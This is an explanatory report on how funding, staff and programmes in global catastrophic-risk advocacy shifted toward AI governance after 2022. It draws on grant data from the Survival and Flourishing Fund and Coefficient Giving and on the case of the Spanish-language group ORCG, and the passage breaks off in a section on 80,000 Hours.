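# How general catastrophic-risk advocates moved toward AI policy after 2023

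## Catastrophic-risk advocacy before 2023, and the events that changed it

Global catastrophic risks are risks of serious harm to humanity on a worldwide scale, whatever their cause. They include severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, the failure of the world's food supply and the loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI). For about a decade before 2023, a small set of research centres, charities and policy groups, funded by a few donors, pressed governments to prepare for all of these risks. Between November 2022 and November 2023, one of the largest donors collapsed, ChatGPT made AI a subject of everyday conversation, and 28 countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration on AI's capacity for catastrophic harm. Much of the field's money, staff and attention has since gone to AI governance, which covers the laws, standards, institutions and company rules meant to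 make AI development safe.

### The terms

Definitions of global catastrophic risk and existential risk vary. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) defines global catastrophic risk as a plausible path to the loss of at least a tenth of the world's population. Existential risk is narrower, covering human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Congress wrote both terms into American law in December 2022 with different definitions (U.S. Code, *Title 6—Domestic Security*, 2022). The law limits existential risk to extinction and sets no death toll for global catastrophic risk, which it defines by events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale."

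The choice affects which risks people prioritize. Someone who cares mainly about extinction will tend to rank AI and engineered pathogens far above a volcanic winter, which would probably leave survivors. If any disaster that kills a tenth of humanity counts, the list of risks is longer and there is less reason to put one at the top.

Broad-portfolio advocacy means pressing governments on several of these risks at once, or on measures that help against all of them, such as national risk registers, stockpiles and emergency plans. These measures are called all-hazards work. A group that lobbies only for pandemic preparedness does catastrophic-risk advocacy, but not broad-portfolio advocacy.

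### Why treat the risks together?

In *A new “all-hazards” approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats*, Sepasspour (2023) traced the risks from nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and advanced technology to common drivers such as geopolitical competition and technological advance. If rivalry between great powers makes nuclear war more likely and blocks agreement on biological weapons or AI, easing that rivalry would help with all three.

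Preparations for different catastrophes also overlap. An asteroid strike, a super-volcanic eruption and a nuclear war could each cool the planet, and Rhodes and Kemp noted that the severe effects to plan for would be very similar. A government can store grain for all three without guessing which will come first. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2014) listed food reserves as a possible measure against multiple risks, along with safeguarding people and knowledge so that survivors could rebuild. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank, told GiveWell that it would be easier to win support for such preparations if politicians could also justify them for hurricanes and droughts. GCRI's *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* argues that policy tends to address one risk at a time and so misses measures that would help against several.

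Advocates also argued that these risks were neglected. GiveWell reasoned that governments and companies have too little incentive to act on improbable events whose harm would fall on everybody. CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, added that civil services often lack the technical expertise and imagination to deal with such risks. In work dating from 2019, Rhodes and Kemp mapped the international arrangements for handling them and found no central body with the power to foresee global catastrophes or coordinate responses. The international ban on biological weapons had a support unit of three people and no means of verification, while the body that oversees the chemical weapons ban had about 500 staff and some €70 million a year. They also found that no international law directly governed the development of high-level machine intelligence, roughly what others call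 artificial general intelligence, so AI was already one of the many gaps identified well before ChatGPT.

GiveWell was sympathetic to this case but had no firm view on whether cross-risk work was better than work on single risks, and felt it understood the single risks better. It also had no clear idea how extra money for the general category would reduce risk. The shared preparations also help more with some risks than with others. Grain stores and bunkers help people live through a disaster that ends, but it is hard to see what they would do about AI systems that had escaped human control. Advocates of breadth could offer the same officials one institution for many dangers, but AI always fitted that offer less well than volcanoes and nuclear winter did.

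### Who did the work around 2021 and 2022

The university centres, chiefly CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, studied AI, pandemics and other extreme risks side by side. GCRI, which Baum and Barrett founded in 2011, worked on combining nuclear war, climate change and pandemics in a single assessment. The Global Challenges Foundation published yearly surveys of the risks. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance paid for the literature review and survey behind *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), a study by UNDRR, the UN's disaster-reduction office, of how hazards grow into global catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute focused most on AI. Daily Maverick's *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge* (2023) reproduced the institute's description of itself, which covered catastrophic and existential risks in general and AI "particularly". A few funders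 with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, supported much of this work. The largest was Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The newest was the FTX Future Fund. The MacArthur Foundation, long a leading nuclear funder, had decided in 2021 to leave that field.

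These groups were small, but they had an audience in Washington. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act on 23 June 2022. That August, former national security officials writing in Breaking Defense (2022) urged Congress to pass it, citing COVID-19 and the invasion of Ukraine as signs that the government underrated grave risks. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs explained why the country needed the law in *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). Its list of dangers, which drew on the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* (2021), included weapons of mass destruction, climate change, ecological collapse, pandemics, asteroids, volcanoes and, last, AI as a potential emerging risk.

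A version of the bill became law on 23 December 2022. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to coordinate one assessment of all these risks across the government, and to report to Congress within a year and every ten years after that. The law's list of threats includes "emerging technologies" but does not mention AI. It is hard to know how much credit the advocates deserve, since much of the persuasion came from the pandemic. But the law closely matched their programme, and it was enacted a few weeks after the two events that would do most to unsettle that programme.

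### November 2022: the FTX collapse

The FTX Future Fund (2022) opened on 28 February 2022 with a plan to give away at least $100 million that year and, in principle, as much as $1 billion. The money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. For comparison, in 2014 GiveWell put the combined budgets of the groups working on catastrophic risk in general at a few million dollars a year, with the two largest at about $1.1 million each.

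AI received a minority of the fund's money. By the middle of 2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, of which roughly $30 million went to biological risk and recovery from catastrophe and $20 million to AI. Another $34 million went to effective altruism itself, and some of that would have trained people for AI work, so the true AI figure was probably higher. One grant allowed Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, to support nuclear weapons policy among other things. Fortune (2022) reported that the total had reached $160 million by 1 September, including $10 million for HelixNano, a startup working on a universal COVID vaccine.

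FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that the fund's team had resigned the day before, warning in an open letter that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had already committed. Another Bankman-Fried foundation paused the remaining instalments of a grant to the news organisation ProPublica. The field lost money it had counted on and the prospect of a second very large donor with its own views about which risks mattered.

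The damage also reached groups that had never taken money from FTX. That same month, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy announced a pause on most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. He gave several reasons: FTX grantees who had lost their funding would now be applying to Open Philanthropy; its own capital had shrunk, partly because Meta's share price had fallen; and the number of people seeking grants kept rising. Open Philanthropy invited those FTX grantees to apply only if they worked in one of the same three areas, so the invitation did not cover Future Fund grantees in space governance or great-power relations.

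The pause ended around the turn of the year, and on 30 January 2023 Karnofsky explained the new rules. Staff had compared nearly every grant of the previous 18 months in these areas, plus a number of FTX grants, in pairs, asking which of the two they would make if they could make only one. They sorted the resulting ranking into tiers and set a cutoff for funding. Under the new standard, Open Philanthropy would have funded about 40 to 70 percent of its own past grants by dollar value, with 55 percent as a reasonable single estimate. Karnofsky stressed that the rest had not been bad grants. The bar had risen because other funding had disappeared and the field had grown. Karnofsky named AI alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, as one of the growing communities.

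These events make it hard to attribute every later change to AI. If a small group working on feeding people after a nuclear war had a Future Fund grant and shrank in 2023, that would look like a result of the turn to AI, even though the cause was the failure of a cryptocurrency exchange. If Open Philanthropy turned down a biosecurity project that it would have funded a year earlier, its higher funding bar might be the whole explanation. But a growing number of AI applicants had helped raise that bar, so the two causes can't be cleanly separated even in principle. Dates and stated reasons help somewhat. A programme that closed in January 2023 because a grant instalment failed to arrive is weak evidence of a move to AI, much weaker than a group with money in the bank that reassigned its staff a year later.

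### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nineteen days after the bankruptcy filing. The first big public appeal was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. It also urged policymakers to work on dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, auditing, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. The letter gathered 31,810 signatures. The institute followed it with policy recommendations on 12 April and, in October, a joint letter with Encode Justice calling for three specific American policies.

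The appeal that politicians quoted was much shorter, a single sentence released on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war." The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology signed too. Read literally, the sentence supports the broad portfolio with AI as a full member, and it doesn't call for spending less on pandemics or nuclear war. But it used the standing of those two risks to raise AI's, and only the part about AI was new.

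Five months later, on 26 October, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted the sentence in full in a speech and announced that Britain would set up the world's first AI Safety Institute to examine and test new models. The government had already put £100 million into an AI taskforce. But Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, also called losing control of AI an unlikely and extreme case, noted that some experts thought it would never happen, and said Britain would not rush to regulate. The first danger he named was that AI could make chemical or biological weapons easier to build.

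The AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK government (2023), 28 countries attended, including the United States and China, along with the European Union. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern, and agreed to hold further summits. Ministers also told the UK Parliament that Bengio would lead a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI.

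The American law that the broad-portfolio advocates had won a year earlier called for a report by 23 December 2023 and another a decade later. By contrast, Bletchley and the months before it produced a new public body with staff to hire, a scientific report that needed contributors, and a series of summits at which governments would want something to announce. Officials were now asking advocates with AI expertise for advice, while anyone with a plan for volcanic winter still had to find an official who would listen.

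### Money, people and published output

Money and people could move toward AI separately after these events. Money moves when a funder decides. An earmarked grant, which a group may spend only on a named project or subject, can redirect an organisation whose leaders would have preferred to work on a broad range of risks. People move more slowly and less visibly. A biosecurity researcher may take a job in AI policy, or may keep the same job but spend half the week on how AI could help someone design a pathogen, a change that wouldn't show up in a headcount.

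Published output is the easiest of the three to count, but also the easiest to misread. Reports appear long after the decision to write them, and one long study can cost more than twenty short briefs. Counts of topics and signatures can also give different impressions. In February 2024, for example, the Future of Life Institute joined the Elders, a group of former world leaders, in a letter on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI. Counted by topic, the letter is broad-portfolio output from an organisation still covering several risks. But it drew 2,672 signatures, about a twelfth of the number on the pause letter, which suggests that the public was far more interested in AI.

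Reweighting is a change in the share of money, staff or output that goes to each risk. A risk's share of money can fall without the amount falling. A funder might spend $100 million a year, $40 million of it on biosecurity. If the budget doubles and biosecurity still gets $40 million, its share drops from 40 to 20 percent, but biosecurity groups lose no funding. If the budget stays at $100 million and the share drops to 20 percent, they lose $20 million a year. The amount holds steady only when the total budget grows by the ratio of the old share to the new one. Inflation, or more groups competing for the same $40 million, can make a steady amount feel like a cut.

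The source of the growth also matters. A donor who came because of ChatGPT and would never have funded pandemic preparedness lowers biosecurity's share of funding without reducing the amount it receives, whereas biosecurity loses money when a donor who used to fund both now funds only AI. Such measures can differ widely. In January 2023, Open Philanthropy had set a standard that would have excluded about 45 percent of its recent grantmaking, yet it still expected its total spending on these causes to stay flat or rise.

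## How the main funders moved their money

Catastrophic-risk groups depend on very few donors. After FTX failed, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) provided most of the field's money, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) was one of the few other large sources. A think tank with ten staff might get half its income from one of them. If that funder loses interest, the think tank has too few small donors to make up the loss and may not find another large one in time to avoid layoffs. A funder's change of priorities also affects groups with years left on their grants, because their directors read the funder's announcements and plan their next applications accordingly.

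In early 2024 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had more than 25 one-to-one conversations about gaps in the field, mostly with senior managers and researchers. The main themes were that the collapse of FTX had left funding even more concentrated in Open Philanthropy, that donors had less to give, and that the number of AI safety projects worth funding had risen sharply. AI safety grew partly through newcomers and partly through existing groups reassigning people. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that had worked on many causes, had started an AI policy think tank.

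Todd thought that at least 60 percent of effective altruism's catastrophic-risk effort now went to AI or to problems that follow from it, though this was a guess rather than a finding from the interviews. The category is broad and includes researchers who study how AI could help someone build a pathogen, who might describe their work as biosecurity.

Concentrated funding also hurts small causes when the main funder's staff don't have time to find good projects in them. When asked why Open Philanthropy did so little on nuclear security, Todd pointed to staff time. In the month a grantmaker spends learning a new field to make a few small grants, they could make much larger ones in a field the funder already knows. So a cause can miss out on funding even when its best projects are good value.

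Todd thought that $1 billion in a new, independent foundation could be worth several times as much as the same sum given to Open Philanthropy. One objection was that this could be true only if Open Philanthropy were spending badly. Todd replied with a rough estimate that if the community has $20 billion to allocate, a second set of judgments that improved its decisions by 10 percent would be worth $2 billion. The new foundation would need to find only one grant that Open Philanthropy had missed for every 20 it made, provided the missed grants were twice as good. Critics answered that the newcomer would have to do this consistently and with comparable overheads. They added that Open Philanthropy would probably leave some grants to the newcomer, which would then be paying for work that would have been funded anyway.

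### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a useful test case because it publishes a list of its grants. It recruits a changing panel of assessors for each round and combines their judgments using software. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round in which twelve assessors, in three tracks, advised a single donor, Jaan Tallinn. For every application, each assessor specified how much good an extra dollar would do at each level of funding. Tallinn similarly specified how much he valued deferring to each assessor. The software simulated many ways of delegating the money, and Tallinn could then make some final adjustments.

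This turns marginal cost-effectiveness, the good done by the next dollar, into a procedure. A zero from an assessor therefore means the money seemed to do more elsewhere, not that the work is worthless. The six Main Track assessors recommended nothing for ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people when a catastrophe wrecks normal farming. Its whole $30,000 came from the three Freedom Track assessors. With panels that small, replacing two or three people could decide whether a minor cause gets funded. Tallinn's stated priorities also guide the assessors. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of who funds AI safety, lists them as liability laws, data-centre certification, off-switches and other limits on AI, along with some constructive uses of it.

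SFF recommended $34.33 million in the round, well above the $10–20 million it had forecast. Juan B. García Martínez then sorted the round's 89 organisations by cause, assigning each to one or two. He looked at their websites and considered only the last two years of their work, because he had seen many grantees turn to AI in that time.

| Cause | Minimum | Maximum | Average | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
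| AI | $28.17m | $30.62m | $29.40m | 85.9% |
| Biosecurity | $2.25m | $2.88m | $2.57m | 7.5% |
| Other catastrophic risks | $0.03m | $0.29m | $0.16m | 0.5% |
| Everything else | $1.32m | $2.89m | $2.11m | 6.2% |

"Everything else" covers subjects such as fertility, longevity, forecasting and mathematics. The minimum for each cause counts only grants to organisations that he was confident worked mainly or solely on it. The maximum adds the full grant to every organisation that worked on that cause and one other, as if SFF had meant all the money for that cause. His best guess is the average of the two. For other catastrophic risks, the minimum is $30,000 and the maximum is $292,000, so his best guess is $161,000. The range is about 0.1 to 0.9 percent of the $34.2 million he counted.

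Averaging in this way has the same effect as splitting each mixed organisation's grant equally between its two causes. AI's minimum and maximum are $2.46 million apart, which is exactly the sum of the gaps for the other three causes, so every organisation that García Martínez put under two headings had AI as one of them.

García Martínez's sorting of the grants hardly affects the result for AI, but it matters quite a lot for "other". The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank that advises on extreme risks, received $565,000, and the Simon Institute received $400,000. Both groups have worked on more than one kind of catastrophe, but he can't have counted either grant under "other", because each is larger than the category's $292,000 maximum. Moving half of each grant there would raise the category to about $640,000, or 1.9 percent. García Martínez expected that no correction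 would move any category's share by more than a few percent. A change of a few percentage points would matter little to AI's 86 percent share, but it would multiply the half a percent in "other" several times over.

García Martínez also had a stake in the answer. Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, describes him as director of the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), a Spanish-language catastrophic-risk group that he co-founded in 2021. *Introducing the new Riesgos Catastróficos Globales team* names him as ALLFED's research manager. Both groups work on risks besides AI, and ALLFED had by then lost most of its SFF support. But anyone can check his count against the public list, and no reasonable sorting would bring AI's share below four fifths.

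He also recalled that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's earlier rounds were more varied, with AI the largest cause but not a majority. The fund's complete list of grants roughly matches his recollection. Groups clearly focused on AI received somewhat under half of the money in the second round of 2022. In the first round of 2023 they received a little over half, and three of them (the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, FAR AI and Redwood Research) together received 37 percent. In a quicker classification of the 2024 round, García Martínez put AI's share at about 77 percent. That figure excludes about $16.6 million more that Tallinn gave in 2024 through a separate committee, including $4 million to Mila, an AI institute in Montreal.

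The next table shows grants to a few groups in those rounds. The first column of grants combines four groups that work on resilience or on many risks at once: ALLFED, GCRI, CSER and Global Shield, which lobbies governments for all-hazards policy. SecureBio and SecureDNA work on biosecurity. The totals up to 2025 are SFF's rounded figures, which Longterm Wiki copied from the fund's home page. The grants include matching pledges, which SFF pays only if the group raises money elsewhere.

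| Year | SFF total | Four resilience and cross-risk groups | CLTR | SecureBio and SecureDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $20m | $1.35m | $1.90m | none |
| 2022 | $16m | $0.44m | $0.91m | none |
| 2023 | $33m | $1.16m | $0.83m | $1.38m |
| 2024 | $41m | $0.59m | $1.08m | $0.38m |
| 2025 | $35m | $0.03m | $0.57m | $2.25m |
| 2026 (main round) | $64m | $0.67m | $1.08m | $1.62m |

In SFF's first two rounds, in late 2019, ALLFED, GCRI and CSER had received about 10 percent of a much smaller total. The four groups' share was about 7 percent by 2021 and 0.1 percent by 2025. The fall doesn't closely match the timing of ChatGPT's release. The groups did badly in 2022, before most of the excitement about AI, and well in 2023. Their share dropped steeply in 2024 and 2025, by which time many more AI groups were asking for money. Biosecurity did better, and the two groups in the last column had their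 best year in 2025, which was the worst year for the four cross-risk groups.

The list shows only recipients, so a missing name may mean that an organisation was rejected or that it did not apply. Rounds also differ in who took part. The late-2023 total includes recommendations from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme whose results the Survival and Flourishing Fund reported with its own, and most of CLTR's money that year came from the Future of Life Institute rather than Tallinn.

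Nearly all of these grants are for general support. SFF moved its money by choosing different groups and by continuing to fund some that had themselves changed direction, not by telling broad-portfolio groups to work on AI. Since García Martínez judged grantees on their recent work, his 86 percent includes both kinds of group.

### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, the larger funder, grew at the same time. Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reported that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, the most in its history and more than 50 percent above the year before. Donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, provided over $200 million of that, more than double the previous amount.

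Grants for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Berger said that more capable AI models had made it easier to run useful experiments, so research was now limited more by money and people than by ideas. The team published a detailed call for proposals, simplified grant approval and made more than 200 grants. Part of the increase came from the team catching up after what Berger described as a slow start.

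Berger's letter also describes how he changed his mind about AI. He had spent most of his time at the organisation on global health and had doubted that AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. Each year he had half expected AI progress to slow down, but it hadn't. In March 2026 he wrote that people with short AI timelines, who expect AI to match human abilities soon, had predicted recent events much better than he had. One of his senior colleagues was building a team to prepare for short timelines. Because Berger is chief executive of the field's biggest funder, his change of mind also affects people who have never thought about timelines.

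However, the $157 million pays for experiments and salaries in machine learning research, not for drafting bills or briefing ministers, so the rise from $46 million isn't evidence that money moved into AI policy. Berger gave no separate figure for AI governance or for work that covers several catastrophic risks.

The *AI safety funder bulletin* puts Coefficient's AI safety giving in 2025 at $400 million. Subtracting the $157 million leaves about $240 million as a rough upper limit for governance, training, recruitment and everything else. But the $400 million is the total of published grants from two of Coefficient's funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks in general, so it may include some money for work across several risks. The bulletin also found only 226 published grants across both funds, while Berger counted more than 200 in technical safety alone. Either the two funds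 made very few other grants, which is hard to believe, or many grants were missing from the public record.

### Did AI money displace other money?

In November 2025, Jacco Rubens published an inflation-adjusted tally of effective-altruist funding. When others asked him to break down the catastrophic-risk part, he found that funding for AI had risen, while funding for other catastrophic risks was about the same as over the previous five years or so. This suggests that AI funding did not replace funding for other risks. If it replaced anything, it was funding for causes outside catastrophic risk, such as global health.

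People who knew the organisations were puzzled by the suggestion that non-AI funding had held steady, and wondered where it was going. One reader replied that ALLFED had made drastic cuts, CSER and GCRI had become smaller, and the Future of Humanity Institute had closed, though not explicitly for lack of funds.

What Rubens counted explains much of this. His breakdown covered only Open Philanthropy's grants, not SFF's. In his main charts, the grants he classed as catastrophic-risk work were for AI, biosecurity and pandemics, and science that supports biosecurity. His breakdown added some other categories, but the total for "other areas" would still be mostly biosecurity, so it could hold steady while small groups working on food resilience or all-hazards policy lost most of their income. Something very similar happened at SFF between 2024 and 2025. Its non-AI funding, which went to two biosecurity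 groups and four cross-risk groups, more than doubled from just under $1 million to almost $2.3 million, but funding for the cross-risk groups fell by 95 percent.

The Future Fund is another reason why a tally of one funder can mislead. A comment on *Historical EA funding data (2022)*, the earlier spreadsheet that Rubens set out to update, put the fund's grants for long-term risks at $97 million, of which only about a fifth was for AI. About four fifths of the money lost when FTX failed had therefore been supporting other work, including biosecurity, institutions that improve public reasoning ($8 million) and relations between great powers ($2 million). Even if Open Philanthropy kept its own non-AI giving steady, the field would have less money for non-AI work.

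The grant labels can also lead to errors. The same commenter looked up Open Philanthropy's AI grants for the first months of 2022, found $1.8 million, and concluded that FTX had given more than ten times as much to AI. The spreadsheet's compiler corrected the mistake. Open Philanthropy had tagged some grants both "longtermism" and AI, but the downloaded file kept only one tag, so a grant of over $13 million from March 2022 appeared only under longtermism. Counting by tag will therefore understate AI's early share, and will overstate its growth if the labelling later improves.

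The data for 2025 were even weaker because Open Philanthropy's public database may have been missing as much as half of that year's catastrophic-risk spending. Rubens withdrew some of his first conclusions, including that total funding had declined steadily since 2022, after readers sent him more figures. Luke Moore and Sjir Hoeijmakers compared 2023 and 2024, including Founders Pledge, Longview Philanthropy and many smaller sources, and found that total funding had risen.

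AI displaced other work only if the money would have gone to that work had AI seemed less urgent. Grant records can't show this directly, because they leave out the projects that were never funded. Coefficient's growth is evidence against simple displacement. If its giving rose by half to about $1 billion, the increase was roughly $330 million, and the extra $111 million for technical AI safety was about a third of that. Coefficient could afford it without cutting anything. But Berger also wrote that the organisation still faced some zero-sum budget decisions between its funds, and that it had traditionally tried to make the last dollar in each do the same amount of good. Under that rule, a large number of good AI proposals raises the standard for applicants in every field, as the growing number of AI applicants had helped to do in January 2023.

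Biosecurity seems to have kept its funding at the largest funder, so the evidence doesn't support a general claim that AI funding came at the expense of other risks. The groups that lost out were the small ones working on resilience or on all risks together. FTX's failure removed one possible source of support for them, and SFF then chose AI groups instead for two years.

### New donors in 2026

By mid-2026 the shortage of money that Todd had heard about was becoming a surplus. The *AI safety funder bulletin* gathered figures for each funder's AI safety giving. Many were best guesses from public information, and some overlapped.

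| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1,000m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| SFF | $35m | $30m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20m |

The expected figures are somewhat doubtful. Longview's is double its figure for the first half of the year. Coefficient's forecast of $1 billion is hard to reconcile with Berger's warning in March that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because its staff had to choose between giving more to existing grantees and building up new organisations that could absorb larger sums later. The estimate for the Survival and Flourishing Fund turned out to be much too low, as the fund expects to distribute $63.64 million from its 2026 main round alone.

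If the table is roughly right, Coefficient's share of AI safety money is falling, from about three quarters in 2025 to a little over half in 2026, even as the amount more than doubles. Todd wanted more diverse funders, and this looks like a move that way, although some of the other money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune is also behind most of Coefficient's grants. He joined SFF's 2026 round as a second donor, and the amounts under his name in SFF's list come to about $29 million. Without them the round would have been about the size of the one in 2025. He and Tallinn are also among the first backers of Lightcone Commons, a new programme that uses SFF's method to run four rounds a year. The assessors are not Coefficient's staff, which may matter more than whose money it is, but if Moskovitz changed his mind, it would now affect three funders in the table.

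The table counts only AI safety, so it doesn't show how much of the new money is for other risks, but there are some commitments to them. Almost all of the $1.62 million that SFF recommended for SecureBio and SecureDNA in 2026 is under Moskovitz's name, as is $562,000 for ALLFED. When two donors both want to support a group, the amount under each name may partly reflect how the process divides the grant between them, so these figures are weak evidence that Tallinn has lost interest in biosecurity. Even with the new donor, the two biosecurity groups received less than in 2025, although the round was nearly twice as large.

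SFF also opened three smaller rounds, which the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* lists as climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment. Climate change is on most lists of global catastrophic risks, but nuclear war, pandemics and food-system collapse did not get their own rounds.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. Its "AI resilience" programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation could become a large new donor to biosecurity, though it approaches pandemics as something AI might make worse. A laboratory working on ventilation or protective masks could qualify, because those measures work whatever the source of the pathogen. A group planning for volcanic winter seems less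 likely to. Macroscopic's interests outside AI are reasoning and democracy, and animal welfare, which don't cover that work either.

Anthropic's shareholders are also possible donors, but the bulletin has no entry for their giving, and their paper wealth doesn't commit them to any cause. In March, Berger expected the AI boom to bring a surge of new philanthropy. Such funding can arrive quickly. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, but by mid-2026 it had announced $130 million in grants.

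## How advocacy groups changed their programmes

A donor's new priorities change an advocacy group's programme only when the group seeks the money, accepts the terms and assigns staff to the work. Between 2023 and 2026 some groups took grants that they could spend only on AI. Others had more freedom, and chose AI because they expected very capable systems soon. Governments also began to want advice about AI, which created work for groups that could give it. Some nuclear and biosecurity specialists stayed in their fields but began to study how AI would affect those fields.

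### Earmarked grants at ORCG

ORCG, the Spanish-language group that García Martínez co-founded, works on the whole range of catastrophic risks in Spain and Latin America. In March 2023 it hired a new team with three priorities: food security, pandemic detection and AI regulation. The team explained in *Introducing the new Riesgos Catastróficos Globales team* that, because money was short, it would concentrate on food security during a nuclear winter and leave the other two priorities until it received more donations.

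Over the next two years the order reversed. In March 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $110,000 to ORCG for AI policy research and science diplomacy in the EU and Latin America. In October it added $212,510 over two years for AI Risk Explorer, a website meant to give policymakers reliable information on how AI might cause serious harm. Both grants came under its programme on advanced AI. Longview Philanthropy supported further work on implementing the EU's AI Act. ORCG had wanted to work on AI regulation from the start, so these funders didn't push it into the subject, but none of this money was for nuclear winter or pandemics.

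In 2024 ORCG was still working on subjects other than AI. Of the 13 main publications it listed for that year, six were about AI, four about pandemics and biosafety, two about food and one about risk management. It surveyed biosafety professionals in nine countries, studied how Argentina could feed itself through a nuclear winter, and reissued its main report on Latin America with a foreword by Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico.

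Funding was much less even across the areas. In November 2024 JorgeTorresC, JuanGarcia and Bas (2024), in *Don't Let Other Global Catastrophic Risks Fall Behind*, told donors that AI work was funded but that most of the projects planned for 2025 in the other three areas would very likely not go ahead without help. A month later ORCG (2024) reported that its AI work was funded through 2025 and that funding shortages in other areas could jeopardise its progress. In 2025 it issued an emergency call because it was at risk of ending every project outside AI. It wanted to raise at least $55,000 within a month to find out whether funders cared enough about those projects for them to continue.

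| Area | Projects in the November 2024 appeal | Projects in the emergency call |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemics and biosecurity | Study of Mexican hospitals' COVID-19 protocols ($25,000–40,000); paper on training needs for the Biological Weapons Convention ($35,000–60,000); report on pandemic preparedness under the North American trade agreement ($25,000–40,000) | Biosecurity workshop in Mexico ($38,000–78,000) |
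| Food after a loss of sunlight | Report on Brazil ($40,000–60,000); exercise with Argentine officials ($55,000–85,000) | Report and advocacy campaign in Brazil ($50,000–85,000) |
| Risk management | Handbook on the OECD's framework for emerging risks ($100,000–150,000) | Direct work with four countries' OECD delegations ($60,000–250,000) |
| Total | $280,000–435,000 | $148,000–413,000 |

The $55,000 was not enough to fund everything on the shorter list. It would have covered either the Brazilian campaign or the Mexican workshop at its lowest price, but not both, and it was less than the smallest budget for the OECD work. This fits ORCG's description of the call as a test of demand.

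ORCG thought Brazil's government might be ready to add catastrophic risks to its national risk management plan. It wanted officials to put a sudden loss of sunlight on the risk register and prepare a response. Brazil could help feed the rest of Latin America after such an event, which ORCG thought might save hundreds of millions of lives. The Mexican workshop would have trained people to identify biological threats and produced free teaching materials for the region. The OECD project offered Spain, Colombia, Chile and Costa Rica workshops, simulation exercises and strategic plans for emerging critical risks, including advanced AI and new pandemics. This project was also short of money, although it covered AI and ORCG had two AI grants.

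There seems to be no public record of whether the call reached its target or any of the three projects went ahead. ORCG may have raised smaller sums privately, or continued one of the projects in another form, as it had already done when it turned the OECD handbook into direct work with delegations. But the two appeals show that by 2025 a group set up to cover every catastrophic risk could plan a year ahead only for AI.

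It is harder to say that the AI grants caused the trouble, because they paid for an AI programme alongside the existing work, and without them ORCG might just have been smaller. The missing sums were also not large. Open Philanthropy's two grants came to $322,510, more than the combined minimum budgets of the six projects in the November appeal. The obstacle was more likely a shortage of grantmakers' time, as Todd thought it was for nuclear security.

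### Choosing AI because of timelines

The careers charity 80,000 Hours had much more control over its direction. It publishes articles and a podcast, gives one-to-one advice, runs a job board and recommends candidates to employers. It doesn't lobby governments, but its advice affects who applies for jobs at groups that do. In March 2025 it announced that it would put its new efforts into helping people work on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

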